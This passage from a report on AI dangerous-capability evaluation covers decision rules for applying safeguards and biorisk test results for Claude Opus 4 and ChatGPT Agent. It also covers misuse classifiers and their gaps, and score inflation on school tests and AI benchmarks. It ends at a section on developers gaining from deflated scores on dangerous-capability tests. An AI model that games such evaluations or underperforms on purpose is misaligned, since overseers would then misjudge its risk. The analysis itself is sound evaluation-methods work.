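The right-hand side is the highest probability of danger at which release without safeguards makes sense. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a committee needs to say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, but doesn't need to put a dollar value on lives. The rule is a simplification because it treats the capability as all or nothing and considers only one set of safeguards.

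### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before testing, a committee thinks there is a 0.2 probability that its model has the capability. It sets the loss from a miss at 100 units and the loss from a false alarm at 5, so the limit is 5/105, or about 0.048. Without a test, the committee should apply the safeguards, because 0.2 is about four times the limit.

Suppose the company has a good test. Its sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it flags) is 0.9, and its specificity (the share of harmless models it clears) is 0.8. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 180 of them and clear 20. It would also clear 640 of the 800 harmless models. Of the 660 models it clears, 20, or 3%, would be dangerous. That is below the limit, so a negative result justifies release without the safeguards.

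Suppose the testers make little effort to draw out the model's ability. Dangerous and harmless models both score lower, so sensitivity falls to 0.6 and specificity rises to 0.9. The test now clears 80 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones. One in ten cleared models is dangerous, twice the limit, so the same negative result no longer justifies release.

| What the company does | Expected cost of misses | Expected cost of false alarms | Total |
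|---|---|---|---|
| Never applies safeguards | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Always applies safeguards | 0 | 0.80 × 5 = 4 | 4 |
| Follows the good test | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Follows the weak test | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 | 8.4 |

Following the weak test costs three times as much as following the good test, and more than twice as much as skipping the test and always applying the safeguards. A company could easily mistake the weak test for an improvement, because it halves the number of false alarms. The good test saves 1.2 units compared with always applying the safeguards, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that to run. With a specificity of 0.8, a negative result justifies release only if sensitivity is above 0.84. Sensitivity is hard to estimate, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous.

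The answer also depends on the costs. The weak test's negative result would justify release if a miss cost less than nine times as much as a false alarm. If the company counted all of F but only a tenth of M, because outsiders would bear the rest, its limit would rise to 5/15, or about 0.33, and it would release the model without safeguards or a test.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind when it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and all its earlier models had needed only Level 2. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the release the policy's "first real test".

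The system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, distinguishes tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. Most were of the first kind, because ruling a capability in usually takes a trial with people. The main biological results were mixed:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without the model | Acceptable if the model improves scores up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
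| Two long virology tasks | Capability ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory troubleshooting | 22.1%, the average for expert virologists | Above it, like the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

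In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write their plans. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and every participant made critical errors. The score with Opus 4 was about 2.5 times the score without it. This was below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company thought it too close to that level to rule the danger out. With groups this small, the true ratio could easily have been higher than 2.8.

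The trial probably could not have confirmed the danger either. The upper cut-off was five times the control group's score, which would be 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Nobody could have reached it unless scores could exceed 100%.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days. They reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own and relied on government partners for those.

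Anthropic applied ASL-3 without having determined that Opus 4 needed it, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them. It could act quickly because, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing the safeguards before any model required them.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

The standard Anthropic used puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model without safeguards. That is reasonable if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Although few people would say that a 5% probability shows a model to be dangerous, it would then be enough to make the safeguards worth applying.

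The standard is incomplete, though, without a number for how low the remaining probability must be. Taken literally, it could never be met, because no test can rule anything out completely, and every model would need the strongest protections. Anthropic did rule out ASL-4, its next level, for Opus 4. It also ruled out ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, even though that model scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. So the company must have regarded some remaining probability as low enough, but outsiders can't tell what it was or whether it was the same for both models.

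### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together lead a model to exceed it. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could miss this gradual change.

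The scores alone would hardly have settled the matter. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the model did no better than its predecessors, which had all beaten the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but fell short of the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On unpublished questions about practical know-how, it beat the 80th percentile of experts (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%).

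SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer improvement on tasks that required searching the scientific literature. It took ten such questions from a very hard test, choosing ones that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT Agent scored below o3 on two of SecureBio's other tests, but those scores are weak evidence of what it could do, because the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning.

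Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Its mistakes could still have wasted months of a partly trained attacker's work.

OpenAI also gave quizzes to contractors who had studied science or engineering but not biology. Each contractor took one quiz with ChatGPT Agent and one without, with an hour for each. On the anthrax quiz, 48 people without the model averaged 37.8% and 33 people with it averaged 36.9%. On a quiz about the toxin abrin, 38 people without it averaged 44.7% and 48 people with it averaged 50.5%. These results make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The contractors used the product with its safeguards on, so the quizzes test whether the whole product helps novices and can't show what the underlying model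 could do.

This distinction became important with the High rating. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked dangerous capabilities.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifiers required "moderate" extra computing and would sometimes block legitimate questions. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder for a thief to copy the large files unnoticed.

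OpenAI published error rates for its filters. One classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks them for dangerous content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, while about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose this balance knowing it would block some safe uses, and planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

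The clearest account of the burden on users concerns a later model, Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic launched it in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months, so the company chose to burden biologists heavily rather than make everybody wait. In August it introduced a more precise filter, which in Anthropic's tests reduced the biology questions passed on by about 85%. If the new filter still catches the dangerous questions, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Fable 5 still can't be used for professional biology research or drug development, because Anthropic continues to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

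Safeguards also have to work to be worth applying. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Such gaps change the decision rule because M includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards in the illustrative example prevented half as much harm, the limit would double to about 0.095.

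### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

Anthropic and OpenAI had little evidence from real laboratories when they made these decisions. Of the seven companies compared in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial that measured how much a model helped people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that the company also ran in 2024, in which eight participants did basic tasks. The pilot found no benefit from the model, but everybody did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. This suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts had thought.

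*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading models, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

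This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a committee starts with a 0.2 probability that models have an effect of that size, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A null result from this trial would lower that probability only to about 0.14.

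The partial results favoured the models slightly. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The whole range is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, although Anthropic's trial measured the quality of a plan, not success in the lab. ASL-3 may therefore have been a false alarm for Opus 4, though it could still have been the right decision given what Anthropic knew at the time.

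Models help novices far more with tasks on a computer than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory can't tell when a model is wrong or don't know what to ask next. Models often gave participants in their study incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

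Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since newer models make fewer errors in this kind of work and novices' ability to get help from models will probably change. Larger trials would help, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against basing decisions about thresholds on studies too small to detect real effects. It also sets the standard of statistical significance for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That standard helps scientists avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but a safety committee should act at much lower levels of confidence and would miss many dangerous models if it waited for such strong evidence. The guidelines' advice to report the size of an effect with its margin of error is more useful for the decision rule.

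### The biological thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI has not changed its biological thresholds since it rated ChatGPT Agent. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known weapons but not novel ones, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has made a stronger statement about Fable 5, saying its assessments show that the model could give a malicious actor significant help. The largest laboratory trial, however, tested models that are now more than a year old.

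Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives some figures for the harm a miss could lead to. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimate that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. For novel weapons, the report estimates that each well-resourced group has a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop one, that each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The report's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups.

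thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low, and doubts that the high end of the range allows for how uncertain the estimates are. The chance of success should also depend on how much the model helps, which is the very thing the evaluations are meant to measure. Anthropic rates the overall biological risk as low but not negligible. Its own estimates show why a low risk can still justify expensive safeguards, although M should include only the part of the damage that they would prevent.

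Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This shows that some users of these models have harmful intentions, but not how close any of them came to making a weapon.

### When every model gets the same rating

In August 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5 High for biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". If a company gives every new model the same precautionary rating, people can no longer tell from the rating whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. Some people found the ratings unclear from the start. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* couldn't see how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

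Tests that nearly every model passes make this worse. Ho and Berg found that models had surpassed human experts on most public biology question sets. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the virologists' average, but Anthropic still judged that it didn't need ASL-3. If a test flags harmless models as often as dangerous ones, a positive result doesn't change the probability that the model is dangerous. The company can't use such a test to rule out the danger, however harmless its model is. Once it has paid for the safeguards, it has little reason to pay for better tests.

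Defenders of precautionary ratings can answer that a rating records a decision, which may be right even when the evidence is poor. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for giving ChatGPT Agent a High rating without definitive evidence.

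The decision rule supports them and also allows for routine safeguards. If better filters reduced F in the example by 85%, the limit would fall to about 0.007. A negative result from the good test, which leaves a probability of 0.03, would then no longer justify omitting the safeguards. The company should apply them to every such model and spend its testing budget on questions that could still change a decision, such as whether a model can help with novel weapons.

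This reply justifies the safeguards but doesn't restore the lost information. To restore it, companies would need to report what they found separately from what they did about it. Anthropic's finding for Opus 4, "we could not rule it out", is much weaker than its finding for Fable 5, "it could provide significant help". Even a rough probability would be better than either, because outsiders could compare it with the costs and check whether the decision followed.

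## Estimating how far rewards for high scores inflate them

A company that weighs misses against false alarms relies on its test's error rates, which can change once people gain or lose by the score. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in American schools, which states and districts began to judge by test results in the 1980s. Scores usually rose within a few years. Some of the rise may have been learning, and the rest was score inflation, the part of a rise in scores that exceeds any gain in the ability the test is meant to measure.

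AI developers have a similar incentive with public benchmarks, because a high score helps sell a model. Developers often gain from a low score instead in a dangerous capability evaluation, but a reviewer can estimate the distortion in much the same way.

### How a sound test can give an inflated score

The testing researcher Daniel Koretz explains the mechanism with an invented example in *Measuring Up* (2008). A magazine publisher wants interns with large vocabularies. The publisher can't test every word an applicant knows, so it picks 40 of middling difficulty, such as "feckless" and "minuscule". Words that everybody knows, like "carpet", or that almost nobody knows, like "vilipend", would not help rank the applicants. The 40 words give a reasonable ranking until somebody stops each applicant on the way to the test and teaches them the words. Most applicants then get high scores, and those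 who listened to the lesson beat those who didn't, whatever their vocabularies.

Suppose there are 10,000 words of this difficulty and one applicant knows half of them. Without the lesson, she would expect to get 20 of the 40 right. After the lesson she gets all 40, which suggests that she knows all 10,000 words, but she has learned only 20 new ones and knows 5,020. Her score has risen by 50 percentage points, while the share of these words she knows has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer who examined only the questions would find nothing wrong, because the test was sound and the words were worth knowing.

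### Which kinds of preparation distort the score

Teachers can raise scores by teaching better, teaching for longer or getting pupils to work harder. Koretz expects these methods, within reason, to produce real gains that also appear on other tests and outside school. Other kinds of preparation are harder to judge.

Reallocation means moving teaching time towards whatever the test covers. This can be desirable, for example if a test reveals that pupils can't solve simple equations. But the time has to come from something else, and scores become inflated if the neglected material also matters. Suppose a maths course has ten equally important topics, the test covers four of them, and pupils have mastered half of each topic. Their teachers then shift time to the tested topics. Mastery rises to 80% in those four and falls to 40% in the other six. The test score rises by 30 points, but mastery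 of the whole course rises by only 6, from 50% to 56%, so 24 points of the gain are inflation.

In that example, pupils know the tested topics as well as their scores suggest. Coaching on predictable features of a test can make scores overstate even that knowledge. Pupils who learn to eliminate wrong answers on multiple-choice tests may get equations right that they could not solve without a list of options. A little coaching can make scores more accurate, though, as when a teacher shows young children how to fill in a machine-readable answer sheet.

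Cheating, such as giving pupils the answers, raises scores without any learning. Tight security can prevent much of it, but can't stop a teacher from dropping geometry because the test rarely includes it. Koretz (2005) argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that writing tests to match the official curriculum doesn't solve the problem either. Such a test still samples only part of the curriculum, and teachers can learn which part.

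According to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more likely they are to corrupt it and distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. Neither observation gives the size of the effect. A reviewer needs to estimate it, because two points of inflation will rarely change a decision, while 20 points often will.

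### A district that changed its test

One way to estimate inflation is to give students an old test that their schools no longer prepare them for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) did this in a large, poor urban district, which it left unnamed. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986 and then replaced it with another, "Test B". In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

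The district reported its results as grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade, and an average third-grader tested in the spring would score 3.7.

| Maths test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, the district's own results | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

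Pupils in 1990 did about four months worse on Test C than pupils had done four years earlier, although the district's results alone suggested that maths scores had dipped when the test changed and then recovered. Test C's publisher had compared pupils with an older national sample, and updating that comparison lowers the 1990 result to 3.7, six months behind Test B. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year behind on Test C, and one was more than three years behind.

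Pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count probably explains little of the gap. Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a second version of Test B with no consequences attached, and the scores were within one month of those on the official version. The district's population had not changed much either, with the share of minority pupils in the typical school moving by less than two percentage points over the four years.

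The researchers also wrote a new test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. Pupils would find these harder even without teaching to the test, so the researchers calibrated the new test in two other districts that did not prepare pupils for Test B. Even after this adjustment, the pupils scored seven months lower on the new maths test than on Test B, and three months lower in reading.

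The reading results were otherwise mixed. Pupils did four months worse on Test C than in 1986, but about as well as they did on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so scores on this new test may not have been inflated much.

### Audit tests in Kentucky and Texas

Few districts drop a test at a time when researchers can study the effect, so a more common method is to compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on an audit test, a second, low-stakes measure of the same ability. In the United States, the usual choice is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more material than a test that every pupil takes in full. It also produces no results for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare for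 it.

Researchers express both gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, and subtract one from the other:

**estimated inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test**

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s and used it to reward and penalise schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a median pupil to about the 77th percentile. Over the same period, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP fell slightly. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the two should have moved more or less together and that the state's gains were "bogus". In maths, gains on the state test were about four times those on NAEP. If NAEP captured all the real improvement, about three quarters of the reported maths gain was inflation.

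In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how schools evaluated teachers and principals. Scores rose so much in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, a national test, including in fourth-grade reading, where both tests covered 1994 to 1998. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations and pupils of colour 0.15, about the same as in the rest of the country. On the state test, gains ranged from 0.31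 for white pupils to 0.49 for the group that gained most. Across the grades and subjects compared so far, Texas's gains on its own test were about two to six times its gains on NAEP. If the NAEP gains reflect the real improvement, between half and five sixths of the reported gain was inflation.

The gap between Black and white pupils was also shrinking on the state test while growing slightly on NAEP. By 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Schools with many poor pupils may have done the most test preparation, since teachers in low-scoring schools reported doing more of it. Some of the apparent narrowing could also have come from a ceiling on the state test, because pupils who already answer nearly everything correctly can't improve much. But a ceiling would also have held down overall gains on the state test, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than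 those on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state maths test was almost unrelated to its average on the other maths test (a correlation of 0.02). Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the schools were not a representative sample, but the result would still worry anyone who used the state test to pick out good schools.

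### What the comparison assumes

Subtracting the gain on NAEP from the gain on a state's test reliably estimates inflation only if the two tests measure the same thing. If the state teaches a topic that NAEP omits and pupils learn it well, the estimate will include real learning.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems, then compared individual questions on the Texas test and NAEP to look for its causes. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-response questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain why Texas students gained more on the state test than on NAEP. Differences in the skills and formats of the questions did explain the gap among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders. In fourth grade, Texas may have taught worthwhile skills that NAEP largely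 missed, or teachers may have concentrated on whatever the state test happened to include. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding which skills the score was supposed to represent.

The comparison also assumes that pupils' effort on the two tests doesn't change over time. Pupils may always try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't affect them, which would lower their scores every year but leave the gain unchanged. But if the stakes of the state test rise and pupils start trying harder on it, the extra effort will look like inflation.

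Finally, the same kinds of pupils must take both tests. Schools can raise an average by keeping weak pupils out of the test or holding them back a year, and Texas schools excluded more disabled pupils over time. Klein and colleagues thought this might have inflated even the NAEP gains. If it did, the comparison understates the inflation on the state test.

The choice of statistic can create an apparent gap between the gains on two tests. States usually report the share of pupils who pass, and how much that share rises for a given improvement depends on the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.1 standard deviations, the pass rate rises by about four percentage points when the pass mark is at the average, but by only half a point when it is two standard deviations below. *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho,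 2008) develops a way to compare tests that doesn't depend on the pass mark or the scoring scale. Reviewers of AI models should be equally wary of comparing how many models exceed the cut-offs on two tests.

### Whether lax security explains the gap

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues that the researchers blamed the wrong cause for inflated scores. The dispute began in 1987, when a West Virginia doctor named John Cannell found that every state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Cannell blamed dishonest educators and lax security, but many researchers later cited his reports as evidence that high stakes inflate scores.

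Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, points out that all but one of Cannell's tests had no official consequences for pupils or teachers. Districts bought the tests and gave them without outside supervision. They could reuse the same questions every year, and teachers could often read the questions in advance. South Carolina, for example, guarded its graduation exam closely but let teachers see the commercial test on which it reported high scores. Phelps concludes that score inflation comes from lax security, whatever the stakes.

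This is a good reason not to use Cannell's data as evidence about high-stakes tests. It doesn't show that secure high-stakes tests are free of inflation, because Cannell published no auditable scores for them. Phelps acknowledges that the superintendents who advertised the results also had something to gain from them, but he doesn't call this a high stake because embarrassment is milder than losing a job or a diploma. People still had a motive to raise the scores, and poor security made it easier.

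Phelps's own statistics do little to support his explanation. He measured inflation by how far a state's scores exceeded the national midpoint, after subtracting the state's advantage or disadvantage on NAEP. States with lax security had slightly more inflation than those with tight security (10.6 points against 8.9). But in a regression on 20 states that included several factors, security had no statistically significant effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Having a high-stakes test somewhere in the state was associated with less inflation, but this was also not significant at the usual threshold. Phelps calls the analysis crude and notes that some states may have described the security of a different test from the one with the inflated scores. The regression also can't show what happens when a state attaches high stakes to the test being measured.

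Phelps's criticism of the 1991 study deserves more weight. Nobody can replicate it without knowing the district and the tests, and the researchers never specified what the stakes were. He also doubts their check on effort, arguing that if pupils did equally well whether or not the test counted, it can't have had high stakes. But the pressure may have fallen on the schools, whose results the district published, rather than on the eight- and nine-year-olds who took the test. Teachers would then have had a reason to prepare pupils for the test even if the pupils had no particular reason to try harder.

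Phelps also asks why two different maths tests should give the same result. He compared four states' standards for young children and found many topics that only one or two states included. A district's curriculum can also change in four years, and a shift towards Test B would lower scores on Test C without anyone doing anything wrong. Koretz and colleagues would answer that the public cares about mathematics, not "mathematics as tested by Test B". Phelps thinks parents would be content with any coherent curriculum. On his view, the district's scores could accurately measure its curriculum, but they would still mislead a reader who took them as measures of mathematics in general.

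Phelps is probably right that security matters, and cheating may have contributed to the gains in Texas, where teachers gave the state test to their own pupils. But Texas also published its questions after each test and wrote very similar ones the next year, so teachers could coach pupils without cheating. To argue that coaching has little effect, Phelps cites a review of 21 published studies of courses for the SAT, the American college admission test. It found average effects of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on maths. These effects are small compared with the gains in Kentucky, but the courses were short, whereas a school can rearrange a whole year of teaching.

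### State and national trends since 2009

Kentucky and Texas may not be typical, because they attracted attention for their large gains. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much broader comparison. It matches 628 two-year changes on state tests with the changes on NAEP for the same state, grade and subject between 2009 and 2024. It excludes 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted schools, and any period in which a state changed its test.

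State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years and NAEP scores by 0.014, a difference of about 0.05. In the periods since 2015, state scores rose by 0.041 while NAEP scores fell by 0.008. Earlier studies found a larger difference of about 0.08, both in four states in the 1990s and in 26 states between 2003 and 2005. Kentucky's reading gain was about 15 times the recent average difference, so reviewers should not treat it as typical. But if a state kept the same test for a decade, a difference of 0.05 every two years would add up to 0.25, about as much as third-graders in Tennessee gained in reading from small classes.

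The study doesn't establish why the trends differ. Inflation would produce this pattern, but so would real progress on material that only the state tests cover. The difference was almost zero from 2011 to 2013 and 0.085 from 2013 to 2015, when few states had comparable tests.

An audit has its own margin of error. NAEP tests only a sample of pupils, so its estimate of a state's two-year change is typically off by about 0.045, which is as large as the average difference that reardon and colleagues were trying to measure. A single state's gap over two years is therefore weak evidence of inflation, but the 628 comparisons together are much stronger evidence.

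A reviewer also cannot correct the scores just by subtracting the average inflation. A state's own test result measures the true change on NAEP with a typical error of 0.091. Subtracting the average difference reduces the error only to 0.079, because some states' scores diverge from NAEP much more than others. reardon and colleagues cut the error to 0.032 by assuming that most of an unusual state gain would not appear on NAEP. Most of that improvement comes from relying on the average, since guessing the average NAEP change for every state would give an error of about 0.036. Adding a state's own NAEP result to the estimate reduced the error to 0.026, so even a noisy audit is worth having.

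### Evidence of real learning

Audit tests have also found real gains under accountability. In Texas, fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than they did nationally. Gains on the state test exaggerated this improvement, and Texas pupils made only about as much progress between fourth and eighth grade as pupils elsewhere.

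Phelps cites other studies that used low-stakes tests to look for real learning. The economist John Bishop found that pupils in places with demanding graduation exams did better on international tests, even several years before graduation. Linda Winfield, of the Educational Testing Service, compared NAEP reading scores in schools with and without minimum-competency tests, which pupils had to pass to graduate. In eighth grade, white pupils in schools with the tests scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, and Black pupils 0.38 higher. She found no advantage in fourth grade.

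These results are hard to explain as inflation, because schools had little reason to prepare pupils for the tests that the researchers used. The cause is less certain, since places that adopt graduation exams may differ in other ways. Still, a reviewer who finds inflation should not assume that the whole gain is false. Maths scores on the old test fell in the 1991 district, while fourth-grade maths in Texas improved on the audit. The two cases would call for different decisions even if both had inflated scores.

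### Public AI benchmarks

AI developers publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, and customers and investors use them to compare companies. A developer can raise a score by making the model more capable. It can also train the model heavily on tasks like those in the benchmark, which is a form of reallocation, or train it on the questions themselves, deliberately or by accident. Benchmark questions and answers often circulate online, where developers collect much of their training data.

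A developer can also inflate a score just by choosing which result to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4. The site's operators disputed how much this practice affects the ranking.

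Chance alone makes the best of many results look better than it is. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will exceed the true one by about 20 points on average. In practice some versions are better than others, so not all of the winner's advantage is luck. But the winning version may not be the one that customers get. Meta's entry, a version tuned for conversation, initially ranked second on the site. The model that Meta released ranked far lower when the site tested it.

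Researchers can measure the effect of leaked questions by writing new ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions word for word tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had seen the questions in training. The most capable models of the time showed little or no drop, so their high scores mostly reflected real ability.

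SWE-bench Verified had more serious problems. It consists of 500 real software problems from open-source projects, and for a time it was the standard test of a model's coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had been trained on some of the problems, which could raise their scores, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could lower them. A small difference in score therefore no longer showed which of two leading models was better at programming.

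Some dangerous capability evaluations also use public question sets. Leaked answers could account for part of the models' lead over human experts on public biology tests, and so cause false alarms.

A reviewer can estimate the inflation by giving the same model the public questions and fresh questions that test the same skills. Suppose it scores 64% on 400 public questions and 55% on 200 fresh ones. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. If the cut-off is 60%, the reviewer would need more fresh questions to be confident whether the model is above or below it.

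The fresh questions might also just be harder. To account for this in the 1991 study, researchers calibrated their new test in districts that had not prepared for the old one. A reviewer of AI models can do the same with an older model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If that model scores 4 points lower on the fresh set, the fresh questions are probably harder by about that much, and the best estimate of the newer model's inflation falls from 9 points to 5.

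## Checking for scores that are too low when a low score is rewarded

A developer that wants to release its model benefits from a low score on a dangerous capability test, so the reviewer has to check whether the score is below the model's real ability. Researchers studying school tests looked for the opposite error, score increases that were too large, because schools benefited when scores rose.

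The same developer wants high scores elsewhere. Finding flaws in software is partly a coding skill, and a company that advertises coding ability will give its model good tools and plenty of time on a public coding benchmark. It has less reason to do so on a cybersecurity evaluation that tests much the same skill. A reviewer can use the company's marketing to see how well it can get the model to perform when it tries.

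### Pressures in the other direction

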